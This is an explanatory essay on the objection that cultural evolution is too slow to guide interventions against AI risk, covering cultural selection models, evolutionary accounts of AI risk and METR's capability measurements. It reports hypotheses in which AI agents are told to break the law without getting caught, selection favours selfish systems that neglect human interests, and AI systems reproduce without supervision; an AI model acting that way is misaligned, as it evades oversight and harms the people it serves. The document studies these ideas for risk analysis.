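# Is cultural evolution too slow to help with AI risk? The timescale-mismatch objection and its replies

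## What does the objection say, and what is it aimed at?

Cultural evolution is change over time in socially learned information, such as beliefs, skills, norms and institutions. Researchers study it much as biologists study the evolution of animals, by asking why some practices become common in a group while others disappear. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this approach to explain why companies and governments might build, and come to depend on, systems that do great harm. Some of them also use it to propose remedies.

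The timescale-mismatch objection to those remedies is that cultural selection takes generations while AI capabilities change within months, so a theory of cultural evolution cannot help anyone intervene in time. This objection combines four or five claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

### How culture evolves

A cultural variant is one of several alternative beliefs, practices or rules that people or organisations can adopt. For example, some cooks rinse rice before cooking it and others don't. Selection cannot act where everybody already does the same thing.

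Variants also have to pass from person to person. When a child learns to cook from her father, the transmission is vertical. When she learns from an aunt or a teacher it is oblique, and when she learns from a flatmate of her own age it is horizontal. The route greatly affects how fast a method spreads. A method that passes only from parent to child moves one step per human generation, whereas flatmates can spread one across a city in a season. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, describe horizontal and oblique transmission as pervasive in culture, giving the example of companies that borrow ideas from competitors.

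Cultural selection is the process by which some variants spread because their bearers survive, grow or attract more imitators than others. If rinsed rice turns out better and guests ask how the cook did it, rinsing spreads. Much of this involves choice. In guided variation, people deliberately change what they learned and pass on the result, as when a cook burns a pan, lowers the heat and then teaches the new method. A cook who copies whichever neighbour serves the best rice is practising payoff-biased imitation. Selection can also act on whole groups. This is called cultural group selection, and it happens when a restaurant chain with a reliable kitchen routine outlasts its rivals or they imitate it. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, call the parts that involve choice "agentic forces" and contrast them with the blind forces of random variation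 and natural selection. They consider the agentic forces quite important, but the objection is most plausible when one has the blind forces in mind.

A short formula, Price's equation, describes how far selection moves a population in one round of copying. In its simplest form:

change in the average characteristic = covariance (relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is the number of successors a variant leaves, compared with the average. Suppose that half the households in a street rinse their rice, that each of them passes its habit on to 1.2 new households, and that each of the others passes its habit on to 0.8. The covariance is then 0.1, and the share of rinsers rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one round. If the same advantage holds, rinsers pass 95 per cent after eight rounds. Had they started as one household in a thousand, they would have needed twenty-five. (The numbers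 are invented, and they assume that everyone copies faithfully.)

The equation gives the change per round, and a round can be any length. Twenty-five rounds take more than six centuries if each is a parent teaching a child over twenty-five years, but about half a year if each is a week of gossip.

### Evolutionary accounts of AI risk

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Darwinian reasoning to AI systems themselves. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. None of these conditions is specific to genes, and he argues that web browsers meet them. Browsers differed, each release built on the last, and users moved from Internet Explorer to Chrome until Microsoft built a browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

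He argues that AI systems meet the conditions too. Many developers will build many systems for different purposes, new systems will reuse the code, data and designs of old ones, and firms will copy the systems that perform well and drop the others. He also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads the agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. In one of his examples, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will generally outperform the first, so competitors will tend to adopt agents like it. Together, these claims imply that the most influential AI systems are likely to neglect human interests, even if some developers build good ones.

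Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that the process has begun. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that displaced such programs perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows developers giving up a safety property for performance. It is weaker evidence that selection favors selfishness, since an opaque system does not necessarily work against its users.

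Early in his account, Hendrycks writes that the number of generations is what matters for evolution, and that while a human generation lasts decades, several AI generations might fit into minutes. Anyone who accepts this already accepts a mismatch between how fast AI systems could evolve and how fast human generations turn over.

Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is towards the less Darwinian end. Engineers with foresight choose the changes, often in large leaps, and developers share improvements so freely that separate lines of descent blur. They think domestication is a better comparison, since breeders can select for docility if they want it. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion conditionally, saying that AI systems could endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Their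 criticism is about who directs the process, so it differs from the timescale objection, though the two are easily confused.

A second account focuses on the societies that adopt AI rather than on AI systems themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well largely because they needed human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in these roles, competition pushes every firm and government to hand over more, because those that resist lose out. Humans could end up with little power without any AI system seizing it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume too uniform a rollout, since American, European and Chinese institutions are already adopting AI at different speeds.

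### Diagnosis and prescription

People use accounts like these for diagnosis, to explain why dangerous variants spread even where few people want them to, and for prescription, to recommend what to change so that safer variants spread instead. Hendrycks attempts both, and his proposals range from the design of AI systems' motives to regulation. Kulveit and colleagues also offer some proposals but stress that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

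The timescale objection applies mainly to prescription, because advice has to reach someone who can still act on it. An explanation can arrive late and still be correct. If a historian works out in 2060 why developers cut corners in 2026, the delay doesn't make the explanation any worse.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) present a formal model in which AI systems that share the same technology can all fail at once, and humans then restore some of them. If humans preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, selection can favour helpfulness even though it uses resources. But working out which systems deserve restoration takes effort, and everyone enjoys the benefits, so selection among humans favours those who skip the work. AI systems may also learn to restore themselves, after which human favour matters less. Lo and Zhao conclude that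 people need to establish effective evaluation and targeted support while they can still shape the evolution of AI. The objection casts doubt on this kind of recommendation, because a habit of careful evaluation would have to take hold among humans before they lose that influence.

Environmental researchers have met a similar difficulty. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) propose in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* that long-term human evolution favoured larger groups that exploited their surroundings more heavily, and that the same processes may obstruct global solutions. Richerson and colleagues make a related diagnosis and conclude that people need deliberate policy-making to evade the effects of blind selection. Both teams treat slow evolution as part of the problem, but neither concludes that cultural evolutionary theory is useless for solving it.

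### The objection, premise by premise

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the worry that society changes more slowly than its machines. According to *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), his theory holds that material culture (technology) advances faster than non-material culture (institutions), and that the gap produces social maladjustment. The paper applies this idea to generative AI, contrasting a doubling of training compute about every six months with institutional frameworks it describes as stagnant.

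Ogburn treats technology as part of culture. AI research is a body of socially learned skills that people copy, modify and pass on, so the rapid progress of AI is an example of fast cultural evolution. The claim that culture is too slow can therefore only mean that some parts of culture, such as laws and safety norms, change too slowly relative to others.

With that in mind, the objection comes to this:

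1. Cultural selection produces good practices only through many rounds of copying and failure.
2. Each round takes years, or a whole human generation.
3. Dangerous AI capabilities may arrive before enough rounds have passed.
4. Guidance that takes effect only after those capabilities arrive is useless.

The conclusion is that a theory of cultural evolution cannot guide intervention against AI risk in time. The first three premises amount to *n* × *g* > *T*, where *n* is the number of rounds needed, *g* is the length of a round and *T* is the time left until the dangerous capabilities arrive. Each of the usual replies addresses a different part of this inequality. Deliberate steering of culture would reduce *n*. Institutional learning, in which an organisation or government changes its rules in response to experience, would reduce *g* if it were quick. Slowing AI development would lengthen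 *T*. Anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to act on a technology's possible harms before they occur, would avoid waiting for a round of failure.

The closest early version of the premise that selection needs many rounds comes from a blog post about companies, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI. Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes fail, but he thinks this falls far short of what selection needs to build anything complex. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can last the 768 generations it takes to spread. A spin-off resembles its parent company only loosely, because much of a company's character depends on its senior officers. If great-great-grandchildren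 hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, no more than four generations' worth of selection can accumulate. He concludes that human designers supply nearly everything complex in a corporation, and that bankruptcy adds a little selection afterwards.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post soon found the weak point, commenting that companies copy each other's successful ideas without anything like reproduction. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even after a national quality award began in 1987. Its advocates had been urging it on them since the 1930s. The exchange identifies the disagreement well, though blog comments can't settle it. Whether selection needs many rounds depends on how much deliberate design and imitation can accomplish, so the test of the premise is whether people can steer cultural evolution on purpose.

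If AI companies have been through too few rounds of selection to spread good safety practices, they have also been through too few to spread bad ones. An objector who thinks that competition is already eroding safety therefore has to explain why bad practices spread faster. One possible reason is that shortcuts are easier to learn than safeguards. Another is that the bad traits evolve in AI systems, which are replaced quickly, while the good ones have to evolve in organisations.

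**Slow rounds.** *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), a paper mostly about extraterrestrial intelligence, comes close to this premise in passing. It states that adults change their values little, so a significant part of cultural evolution has to wait for one generation to replace another. It then mentions AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in 24 hours of playing against itself. But one program mastering board games is a very different kind of change from a shift in the values of whole populations. The same passage also reports that scientific output doubles every nine years, which is fast for anything cultural. Culture therefore has no single speed, and the premise needs measured rates for the particular things that would have to change. The relevant rates are how fast culture evolves in general,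 how quickly safety practices spread among frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), and how quickly companies and governments learn from incidents.

**Early arrival.** This part of the objection is a forecast, and the writers who come closest to making it are cautious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI progress compresses generations of advance into short periods, and suggests that regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures "might lag behind". Kulveit and colleagues write that AI development may outstrip the adaptive capacity of regulatory institutions. Since the premise is only that this may happen, the conclusion can only be that evolutionary guidance may come too late, and how worrying that is depends on how probable it is. The premise also leaves open which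 rate of AI change to compare with culture: the growth of a model's abilities, the rate at which people put it to use, or the onset of serious harm. Intelligent machines also now affect how culture varies, spreads and undergoes selection, as *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) recounts from earlier work, so AI is altering the cultural side of the comparison too.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the strongest reason to think that cultural adaptation is useless if it comes late. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Humans have evolved no biological or cultural mechanisms for managing such risks, because their coping strategies come from long experience of dangers that leave survivors to learn from them, such as wild animals and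 hostile individuals. Bostrom therefore rejects a reactive approach. If the first failure is final, no culture can learn from it, however fast it evolves.

Many harms from AI leave survivors, however, and late guidance can still help after a harm that people can repair. Gradual disempowerment is an intermediate case. It would happen in stages, so advice could come too late for one stage but in time for the next, although Kulveit and colleagues expect the final stage to be permanent. The premise depends on whether governments and developers can act before the harm, or slow AI down enough to gain time.

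### Who has made the objection

The argument above is a reconstruction. No author appears to have combined the four premises into a criticism of cultural-evolution accounts of AI risk, though someone may have done so in a less visible source. Yudkowsky wrote about corporations and self-copying machines, in reply to a claim that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Bostrom wrote about how to classify and manage existential risks, and Ogburn's concept of cultural lag doesn't require a theory of selection.

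Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct*, uses the phrase nearest to the objection's name. He suspects a "temporal mismatch" in which general intelligence seems to create existential risks faster than it develops the means to reduce them. He questions the assumption that general intelligence is valuable for a species' survival. He says culture passes on knowledge far faster than genes do, which might let a species learn to manage such risks, but that it spreads dangerous technology just as readily.

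*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a related argument in policy terms. It considers the reassurance that "institutions will adapt", and grants that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards for managing their hazards. It argues that these precedents show improvement is possible, but not whether or when safeguards will be adequate in a particular case. This claim is more modest than the timescale objection and easier to defend.

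The argument assembled from these pieces also depends on a premise that none of them contains, that advice drawn from the theory has to work through the same slow process the theory describes. That is not true of theories in general. A geologist can tell a town in an afternoon where not to build, although the fault beneath it moves a few centimetres a year. Evolutionary accounts of AI risk might likewise yield quick advice, for instance about which incentives to change first. It would still be unclear how soon the recommended interventions could work and whether cultural evolution would contribute to their success.

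## How fast does culture evolve?

The speed of cultural evolution can mean how much a trait changes in a given time, such as how much thinner the walls of cooking pots become over a century. It can also mean how long a variant takes to spread, such as how many years it takes for most potters in a region to adopt the wheel. Pots can stay the same thickness while every potter switches to the wheel, so we can't infer one speed from the other. The premise that each round of cultural selection takes years or a whole generation is about how long variants take to spread, but the largest sets of measurements are of how much traits change.

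### Rates of change in artefacts

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Biologists had already compiled the animal rates from living populations and fossils. He based the artefact rates on published archaeological measurements of the same dimension at different dates in the same place, such as the length of arrowheads in Saskatchewan, the thickness of pots in Missouri, the diameter of clay pipe stems in New England and the length of Iroquois longhouses in Ontario. Most of the artefact data comes from North America.

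Perreault expressed every rate in darwins, a unit that lets one compare a finch's beak with a farmhouse because it counts proportional change:

rate in darwins = |ln(*x*₂ / *x*₁)| / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If the pots in a village thicken from 6.0 to 6.6 millimetres over a century, the rate is ln(1.1) / 0.0001, or about 950 darwins.

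On average the artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187. Comparing these averages is misleading because, for both artefacts and animals, the measured rate falls as the interval between measurements grows. A trait may grow, shrink and grow again over a long interval, but the rate reflects only the net change. Sizes also have limits. An arrowhead can't lengthen forever, so dividing its change in length by longer and longer intervals gives lower and lower rates.

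To get round this, Perreault fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two lines at the same interval. The lines meet at an interval of about a month, where both give a change of around 1 per cent. Over one year a typical artefact dimension changes by 2.2 per cent and a typical animal dimension by 1.4 per cent. Over 1,000 years the figures are 42 per cent and 6 per cent. Culture is therefore faster, and the difference grows with the length of the interval.

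These figures also show that a rate measured over one interval can be badly wrong for another. An arrowhead that grew by 2.2 per cent every year would be billions of times longer after a millennium, whereas the typical change over that time is 42 per cent. Perreault suggests that the same effect partly explains why recent technology seems to change faster than ancient technology, since archaeologists can usually date recent objects at shorter intervals. Likewise, if we measure AI over months and culture over centuries, culture will seem slower partly because of the intervals we chose.

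Perreault then recalculated the rates per generation, assuming a human generation of twenty years. On this measure, culture evolved faster than animals did at every interval, including those shorter than a human generation. Artefacts, at least, can therefore change before children replace their parents. He describes culture as allowing a long-lived species to adapt on timescales otherwise open only to short-lived ones.

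Perreault's sample probably leaves out some of the fastest changes. When pots in one place suddenly look different, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants changed their methods or other people moved in. He used only cases where the same population seemed to have stayed, which favours gradual change. But he also gives examples of great stability, such as Japanese smiths making swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

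*The pace of modern culture* (Lambert and colleagues, 2020) found that pop songs, novels, cars and clinical papers changed about as fast as many animal populations. This is evidence against the assumption that mass media and modern markets make all culture change quickly. A particular song or car design can still become popular within weeks while the average across the whole market hardly changes.

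Neither study measured norms or institutions, and Perreault says it is unclear how far his findings extend to these or to political structures. There are reasons to expect them to evolve at a different rate. A potter who tries a thinner pot risks cracking it, but someone who breaks a norm may face punishment from everyone else, and an official who wants to change a law needs others to agree.

The evidence on institutions is mostly qualitative. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) write in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that institutions changed so slowly for most of human history that individuals could hardly notice, whereas today they can. They also point out that populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions, which they attribute to this slowness. If institutions adjusted quickly to circumstances, they would probably be more similar.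 But the paper gives no rate to compare with Perreault's.

Average rates of change may also hide the periods that matter most. In a review of data on past societies, Peter Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets found long periods of apparent stability interrupted by rapid change. An institution that stays the same for two centuries and then changes completely within ten years has a low average rate, but that average is a poor guide to whether the institution could change during a crisis.

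### From advantage to adoption time

To estimate how long a variant takes to spread, one needs a model of adoption. Suppose that a share *p* of a population has adopted the variant, and that adopters gain on everyone else at a constant rate *s*. The simplest model is the logistic equation:

d*p*/d*t* = *s p* (1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is small when almost nobody or almost everybody has the variant, because people then rarely meet anyone who does things differently. It is also the variance of a yes-or-no trait. The logistic equation is therefore a continuous version of Price's equation, in which selection changes a population in proportion to both the variant's advantage and the variation in the population.

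In this model the odds of adoption, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow exponentially at rate *s*. The odds are 1 to 19 at 5 per cent adoption and 19 to 1 at 95 per cent, which is 361 times higher. Since ln(361) is about 5.9, going from 5 to 95 per cent takes about 5.9/*s*.

| Advantage *s* (illustrative) | Doubling time while the variant is rare | Time from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per 25-year generation | 87 years | about 740 years |
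| 0.2 per year | 3.5 years | 29 years |
| 0.6 per year | 14 months | 10 years |
| 2 per year | 4 months | 2.9 years |

Nobody measured these values of *s*, but the equation can also be used to find the *s* that a given deadline requires. For a practice to spread within ten years, *s* must be at least about 0.6 per year, which means adopters double roughly every fourteen months at first. The premise about slow rounds therefore depends on how large an advantage safety practices can realistically have, and deliberate choice might increase that advantage.

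Starting at 5 per cent leaves out an early stage that can take nearly as long as the rest. Growing from 0.1 per cent of people to 5 per cent takes about 4/*s*, which is two years at an advantage of 2 per year and about 500 years at 0.2 per generation. During that time hardly anybody would notice that the practice was spreading.

The model assumes a large population in which everyone can copy everyone else. In an industry of a dozen companies, 5 per cent is less than one company, and one company's decision can move adoption by eight percentage points. The model also assumes that a variant's advantage stays the same however many people have adopted it, which is often false for norms. Driving on the left, for example, is dangerous unless everyone else does it too.

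### When groups replace groups

Cultural group selection has given the objection its most striking numbers. Joseph Henrich (2004), an anthropologist, explains in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation* how Price's equation divides selection into two parts:

change in the average = (advantage between groups × variation between groups) + average of (advantage within groups × variation within groups)

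Some practices, such as sharing a catch, harm the individual but help the group. Within each group, sharers do worse than the others, so the second part is negative. Groups with many sharers do better than groups with few, so the first part is positive. Such a practice spreads only if the first part outweighs the second, which requires groups to remain different from each other.

Genetic differences between groups rarely last when the groups mix. Henrich imagines a group of altruists and a group of egoists that exchange 5 per cent of their members each generation. After about forty generations, nearly all the variation is within the groups rather than between them. Cultural differences can survive this mixing because newcomers tend to adopt local practices. People copy whatever most of their neighbours do, a tendency Henrich calls conformist transmission, and they often punish those who don't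 conform.

But conformity also makes each group hard to change from within. It preserves the differences between groups that group selection acts on, but it slows the whole process, because groups settle into stable patterns and may keep them for long periods until competition between groups favours one pattern over another.

The speed of cultural evolution depends on how one group's practices displace another's. According to Henrich, the slowest way is for some groups to have more children than others. He thinks this probably explains how early farmers displaced hunter-gatherers over millennia. Groups may also defeat and absorb their rivals, and there is a data-based estimate of how fast this happens.

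Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, collected ethnographic records of how often clans in New Guinea disappeared. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Typically, a clan lost a war with a neighbour and its members, most of whom survived, scattered to live with relatives in other clans. Henrich reports that Soltis and his co-authors estimated from such data that a cultural trait that benefits the group could take over completely in 500 to 1,000 years.

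A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that clans without a useful variant break up at the median rate, that clans with it never do, and that the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a clan has the variant then rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, in each generation. The variant takes about 32 generations, or 800 years, to spread from 5 to 95 per cent of clans. At the highest rate of break-up it takes about 390 years, and at the lowest more than 9,000. These assumptions favour fast selection, since no custom fully protects a clan from breaking up.

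The estimate of how fast a trait could spread is inferred from how often clans disappeared, not from observations of a trait spreading. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which cultural variants the conflicts might have favoured.

Turchin raises a more serious difficulty. The clans that fought each other mostly belonged to the same ethnolinguistic group and presumably shared much of their culture, so when one clan replaced another, the language and many customs stayed the same. Whole ethnolinguistic groups seldom disappeared, judging by the more than 1,000 languages on the island. So 500 to 1,000 years might be right for a custom that differs from clan to clan, but a custom that differs only between peoples would take much longer. He attributes the slow turnover of peoples to mountains and thick forest, and contrasts New Guinea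 with the Eurasian steppe, where successive peoples spread across thousands of kilometres.

Conquest can also be quicker. Around 1820 the Nuer of southern Sudan began to expand into the territory of the Dinka, who had the same technology and a similar environment. Within about a century the Nuer had driven off, killed or absorbed many of the Dinka, and Nuer customs had spread with them. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, following the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, attribute the Nuer's success to their customs for bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. These customs supported larger tribal systems, which could field more fighters. Henrich describes the expansion as one of the best-documented cases of cultural group selection. Cases that are easy to document may well be unusually fast, so we can infer little about the usual speed from this one.

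### Copying successful neighbours

A group can also abandon an unsuccessful practice without breaking up, if its members copy people in a more successful group. Henrich calls this form of payoff-biased imitation "prestige-biased group selection" and thinks it can probably work over decades or centuries. Robert Boyd and Richerson provided the mathematical argument in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002). They extended a standard model of imitation to a population divided into groups and found that norms that benefit the group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions.

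*Coordination and norms*, a Cultural Evolution Society teaching unit based on that work, gives a simpler version that can be worked through by hand. Traders can use either standard weights or their own. If both traders in an exchange use standard weights, each gains δ. If only one does, that trader loses *h*. Anyone who uses standard weights also gives their trading partner a benefit *g*, since honest weights protect the partner too.

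If a share *p* of traders uses standard weights, the average payoffs are:

users: *p*(1 + δ + *g*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)

others: *p*(1 + *g*) + (1 − *p*)

Subtracting one from the other gives *p*δ − (1 − *p*)*h*, so users do better only when *p* exceeds *h*/(δ + *h*), which is one third when δ = 1 and *h* = 0.5. Standard weights spread through the market when *p* is above this threshold and die out when it is below, even though everyone would be better off if everyone used them.

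Users and non-users receive the benefit *g* alike, so it gives nobody a reason to switch and does not appear in the result. In this model, a norm's spread depends on what individuals gain by coordinating and what they lose by going first, so a norm may be enormously valuable to the population without spreading any faster.

The threshold also means that time alone may not be enough for a practice to spread. If a practice starts at 20 per cent, waiting doesn't help, because selection works against it. If it starts just above the threshold, it spreads, but very slowly at first. If the payoff difference replaces *s* in the logistic equation, a practice that starts at 34 per cent takes nearly twice as long to reach 95 per cent as one that starts at 40 per cent. Persuading a few more people to adopt it at the beginning can therefore save a great deal of time.

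The Cultural Evolution Society's unit then adds a second group. Each simulated agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent, and is more likely to copy that agent if it is doing better. When the payoffs differ by 1, the agent with the lower payoff copies the other about 73 per cent of the time. At the start, 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second follow the better norm. If agents observe only their own group, the norm takes over the first group and disappears from the second. If 1 per cent of their observations are of outsiders, a few members of the second group occasionally adopt the norm, but it doesn't catch on. At 2 per cent, after some fluctuation, it takes over the second group as well.

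The norm can spread to a second group without either group collapsing, because members of the second group see that outsiders are better off and copy them. Those who switch do badly at first, because most of their neighbours still follow the old norm. But if enough people switch at about the same time, the share following the new norm passes the threshold, and others in the group then copy their more successful neighbours. The higher the threshold, the more contact between groups this requires.

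Imitation also lets a group combine good practices from different neighbours, whereas conquest may destroy the loser's good practices along with its bad ones. For example, a group can take an efficient inheritance rule from one neighbour and a way of organising building work from another. Boyd and Richerson's model allows for this kind of recombination. Useful norms can then evolve in different places at the same time, and later groups don't have to discover each in turn.

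The models measure time in rounds of copying, not in years, so Henrich's "decades or centuries" is a judgement about how long those rounds take. The models also don't guarantee that people will copy the right things. The Cultural Evolution Society points out that its model makes both the norms and their payoffs easy to observe. It mentions the cargo cults of the Pacific after the Second World War, whose followers built wooden control towers hoping to obtain American wealth. They could see that the Americans were rich but not why. The problem is worse for precautions against rare accidents, because a group that takes them may look no better off than its neighbours for years.

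Studies of how real innovations spread support both the fast and the slow side of this account. Henrich cites evidence that new practices reach a community sooner when its respected members adopt them early. He also notes that many innovations start slowly and take off once they reach a critical mass. He thinks conformity explains this, since people who copy the majority will ignore a new practice until it becomes common. If he is right, a plain logistic curve would overestimate how fast a practice spreads in its early years.

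Henrich regards the slowness of group selection as a strength of the theory. He argues that rates measured in decades, centuries and millennia fit human history, because genetic evolution is too slow to explain it and rational choice would have produced the changes too fast. Anyone who uses the theory to plan for the next few years has to rely mainly on its faster mechanisms, especially imitation, and can't assume that evidence about the slower ones applies.

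### Nations, companies and a single planet

The organizations that would have to adopt new practices also turn over at different rates. Waring and colleagues put the generation time of about 200 nations at around 250 years, whereas an estimated 300 million companies last less than 20 years on average. They expect companies to adapt dramatically faster than territorial governments through selection and learning, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

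If a practice had an advantage of 0.2 per round and spread only as new organisations replaced old ones, going from 5 to 95 per cent would take about 7,400 years among nations and nearly 600 even among companies. Companies can change much faster only because they imitate each other and redesign themselves while still in business, and nations likewise copy each other's laws without being replaced. An organisation's lifespan is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it can adopt a rule. Most of the 300 million companies also don't interact, so the large total doesn't mean that any particular industry has many variants to choose from.

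Fast evolution may also go in the wrong direction. Waring and colleagues found that carbon emissions per person are higher in countries with a higher Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and that total emissions are higher in large corporations with more revenue. They infer that selection probably favours higher emissions in both kinds of group. The correlation alone can't establish this, since a company that sells more will usually burn more fuel whether or not anyone copies it. They also give a reason to expect companies to be worse than countries. A country that exhausts its own forests or water suffers the consequences, so selection should at least favour protecting critical resources within its borders. A company has no such territory, so selection should favour acquiring resources even when the damage falls on others or comes later.

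Waring and colleagues identify an obstacle to evolving practices that must cover the whole world, which they call the population structure problem, and more time would not remove it. Selection among groups requires several groups that differ, so that the more successful can outlast the others or attract imitators. A village can evolve better rules for its pasture because other villages have different rules. Rules for managing the whole planet can't evolve this way, because that would require several global societies, each in control of its own planet.

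Meanwhile, selection continues among the smaller groups that do exist. Competition between them can strengthen cooperation within each group, as it seems to have done among rival gangs of lobster fishers, but it also rewards groups for taking more of the resources they share. Rules for protecting a resource usually appear after the means to exploit it. Whaling ships came first, then whales declined, and later countries signed treaties to limit whaling. Waring and colleagues think that such rules emerge most reliably within a society of the same scale as the problem, which is why countries fine polluters at home more often than they fine each other.

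This problem differs from the timescale objection, since even a million years of selection among nations might not produce a global rule. Waring and colleagues developed the argument for environmental problems, but it would apply to any danger that one group can impose on all the others. It would not apply to every part of the response to such a danger. Groups can try different methods of inspection or accident reporting on a small scale, and others can copy the methods that work, but an arrangement that binds the entire world can't be tested against rivals.

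Waring and colleagues don't conclude that global cooperation is impossible, and they say researchers still need to test the problem with formal models. States have negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Models of cultural group selection leave out foresight and complex reasoning, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. If people do create global institutions strong enough to manage the biosphere, Waring and colleagues expect them to do it "in spite of" group-level cultural evolution.

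## Which rate of AI change should culture be compared with?

People who say that AI changes within months usually mean that the best models gain new abilities within months. But a model might become able to audit a company's accounts in 2026, most companies might not let it do so until 2035, and any effect on fraud might take even longer to appear. Capability, deployment and effect on society change at different rates. Cultural change seems far slower than growth in capability, but the gap is much smaller when culture is compared with deployment.

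### Capability

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, devised the measure behind most claims about the speed of AI progress. This measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve relating each model's success to the time the humans needed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

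*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) estimated the trend again with a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time depended heavily on the starting date.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
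| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The reversals that lowered Perreault's long-run rates can't explain this pattern, because the record time horizon can only rise. Either progress has sped up, or the tasks make recent gains look larger than they are.

Some evidence suggests that the tasks do exaggerate them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR puts an early version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out two years later, at 60 minutes. Much of the growth in those years was therefore within the easier range, below 30 minutes.

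Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. The Institute used METR's data, so its figure isn't an independent check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

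The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but if every horizon is off by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task difficulty would change the doubling time. For example, if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than the measured growth.

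METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours can't be measured reliably with the tasks it was using until the autumn of 2026. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even with errors this large, a forecaster can sometimes tell whether progress is faster or slower than she expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that in January she expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

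The tasks are also tidier than most work. A computer can score them, nobody else is involved, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from this, and from the small and unrepresentative group of people METR timed, that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. That is too strong as a claim about whether capability is growing, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, though with very different horizons. But it is a fair warning against assuming that AI has the same horizon in other domains as it does in software.

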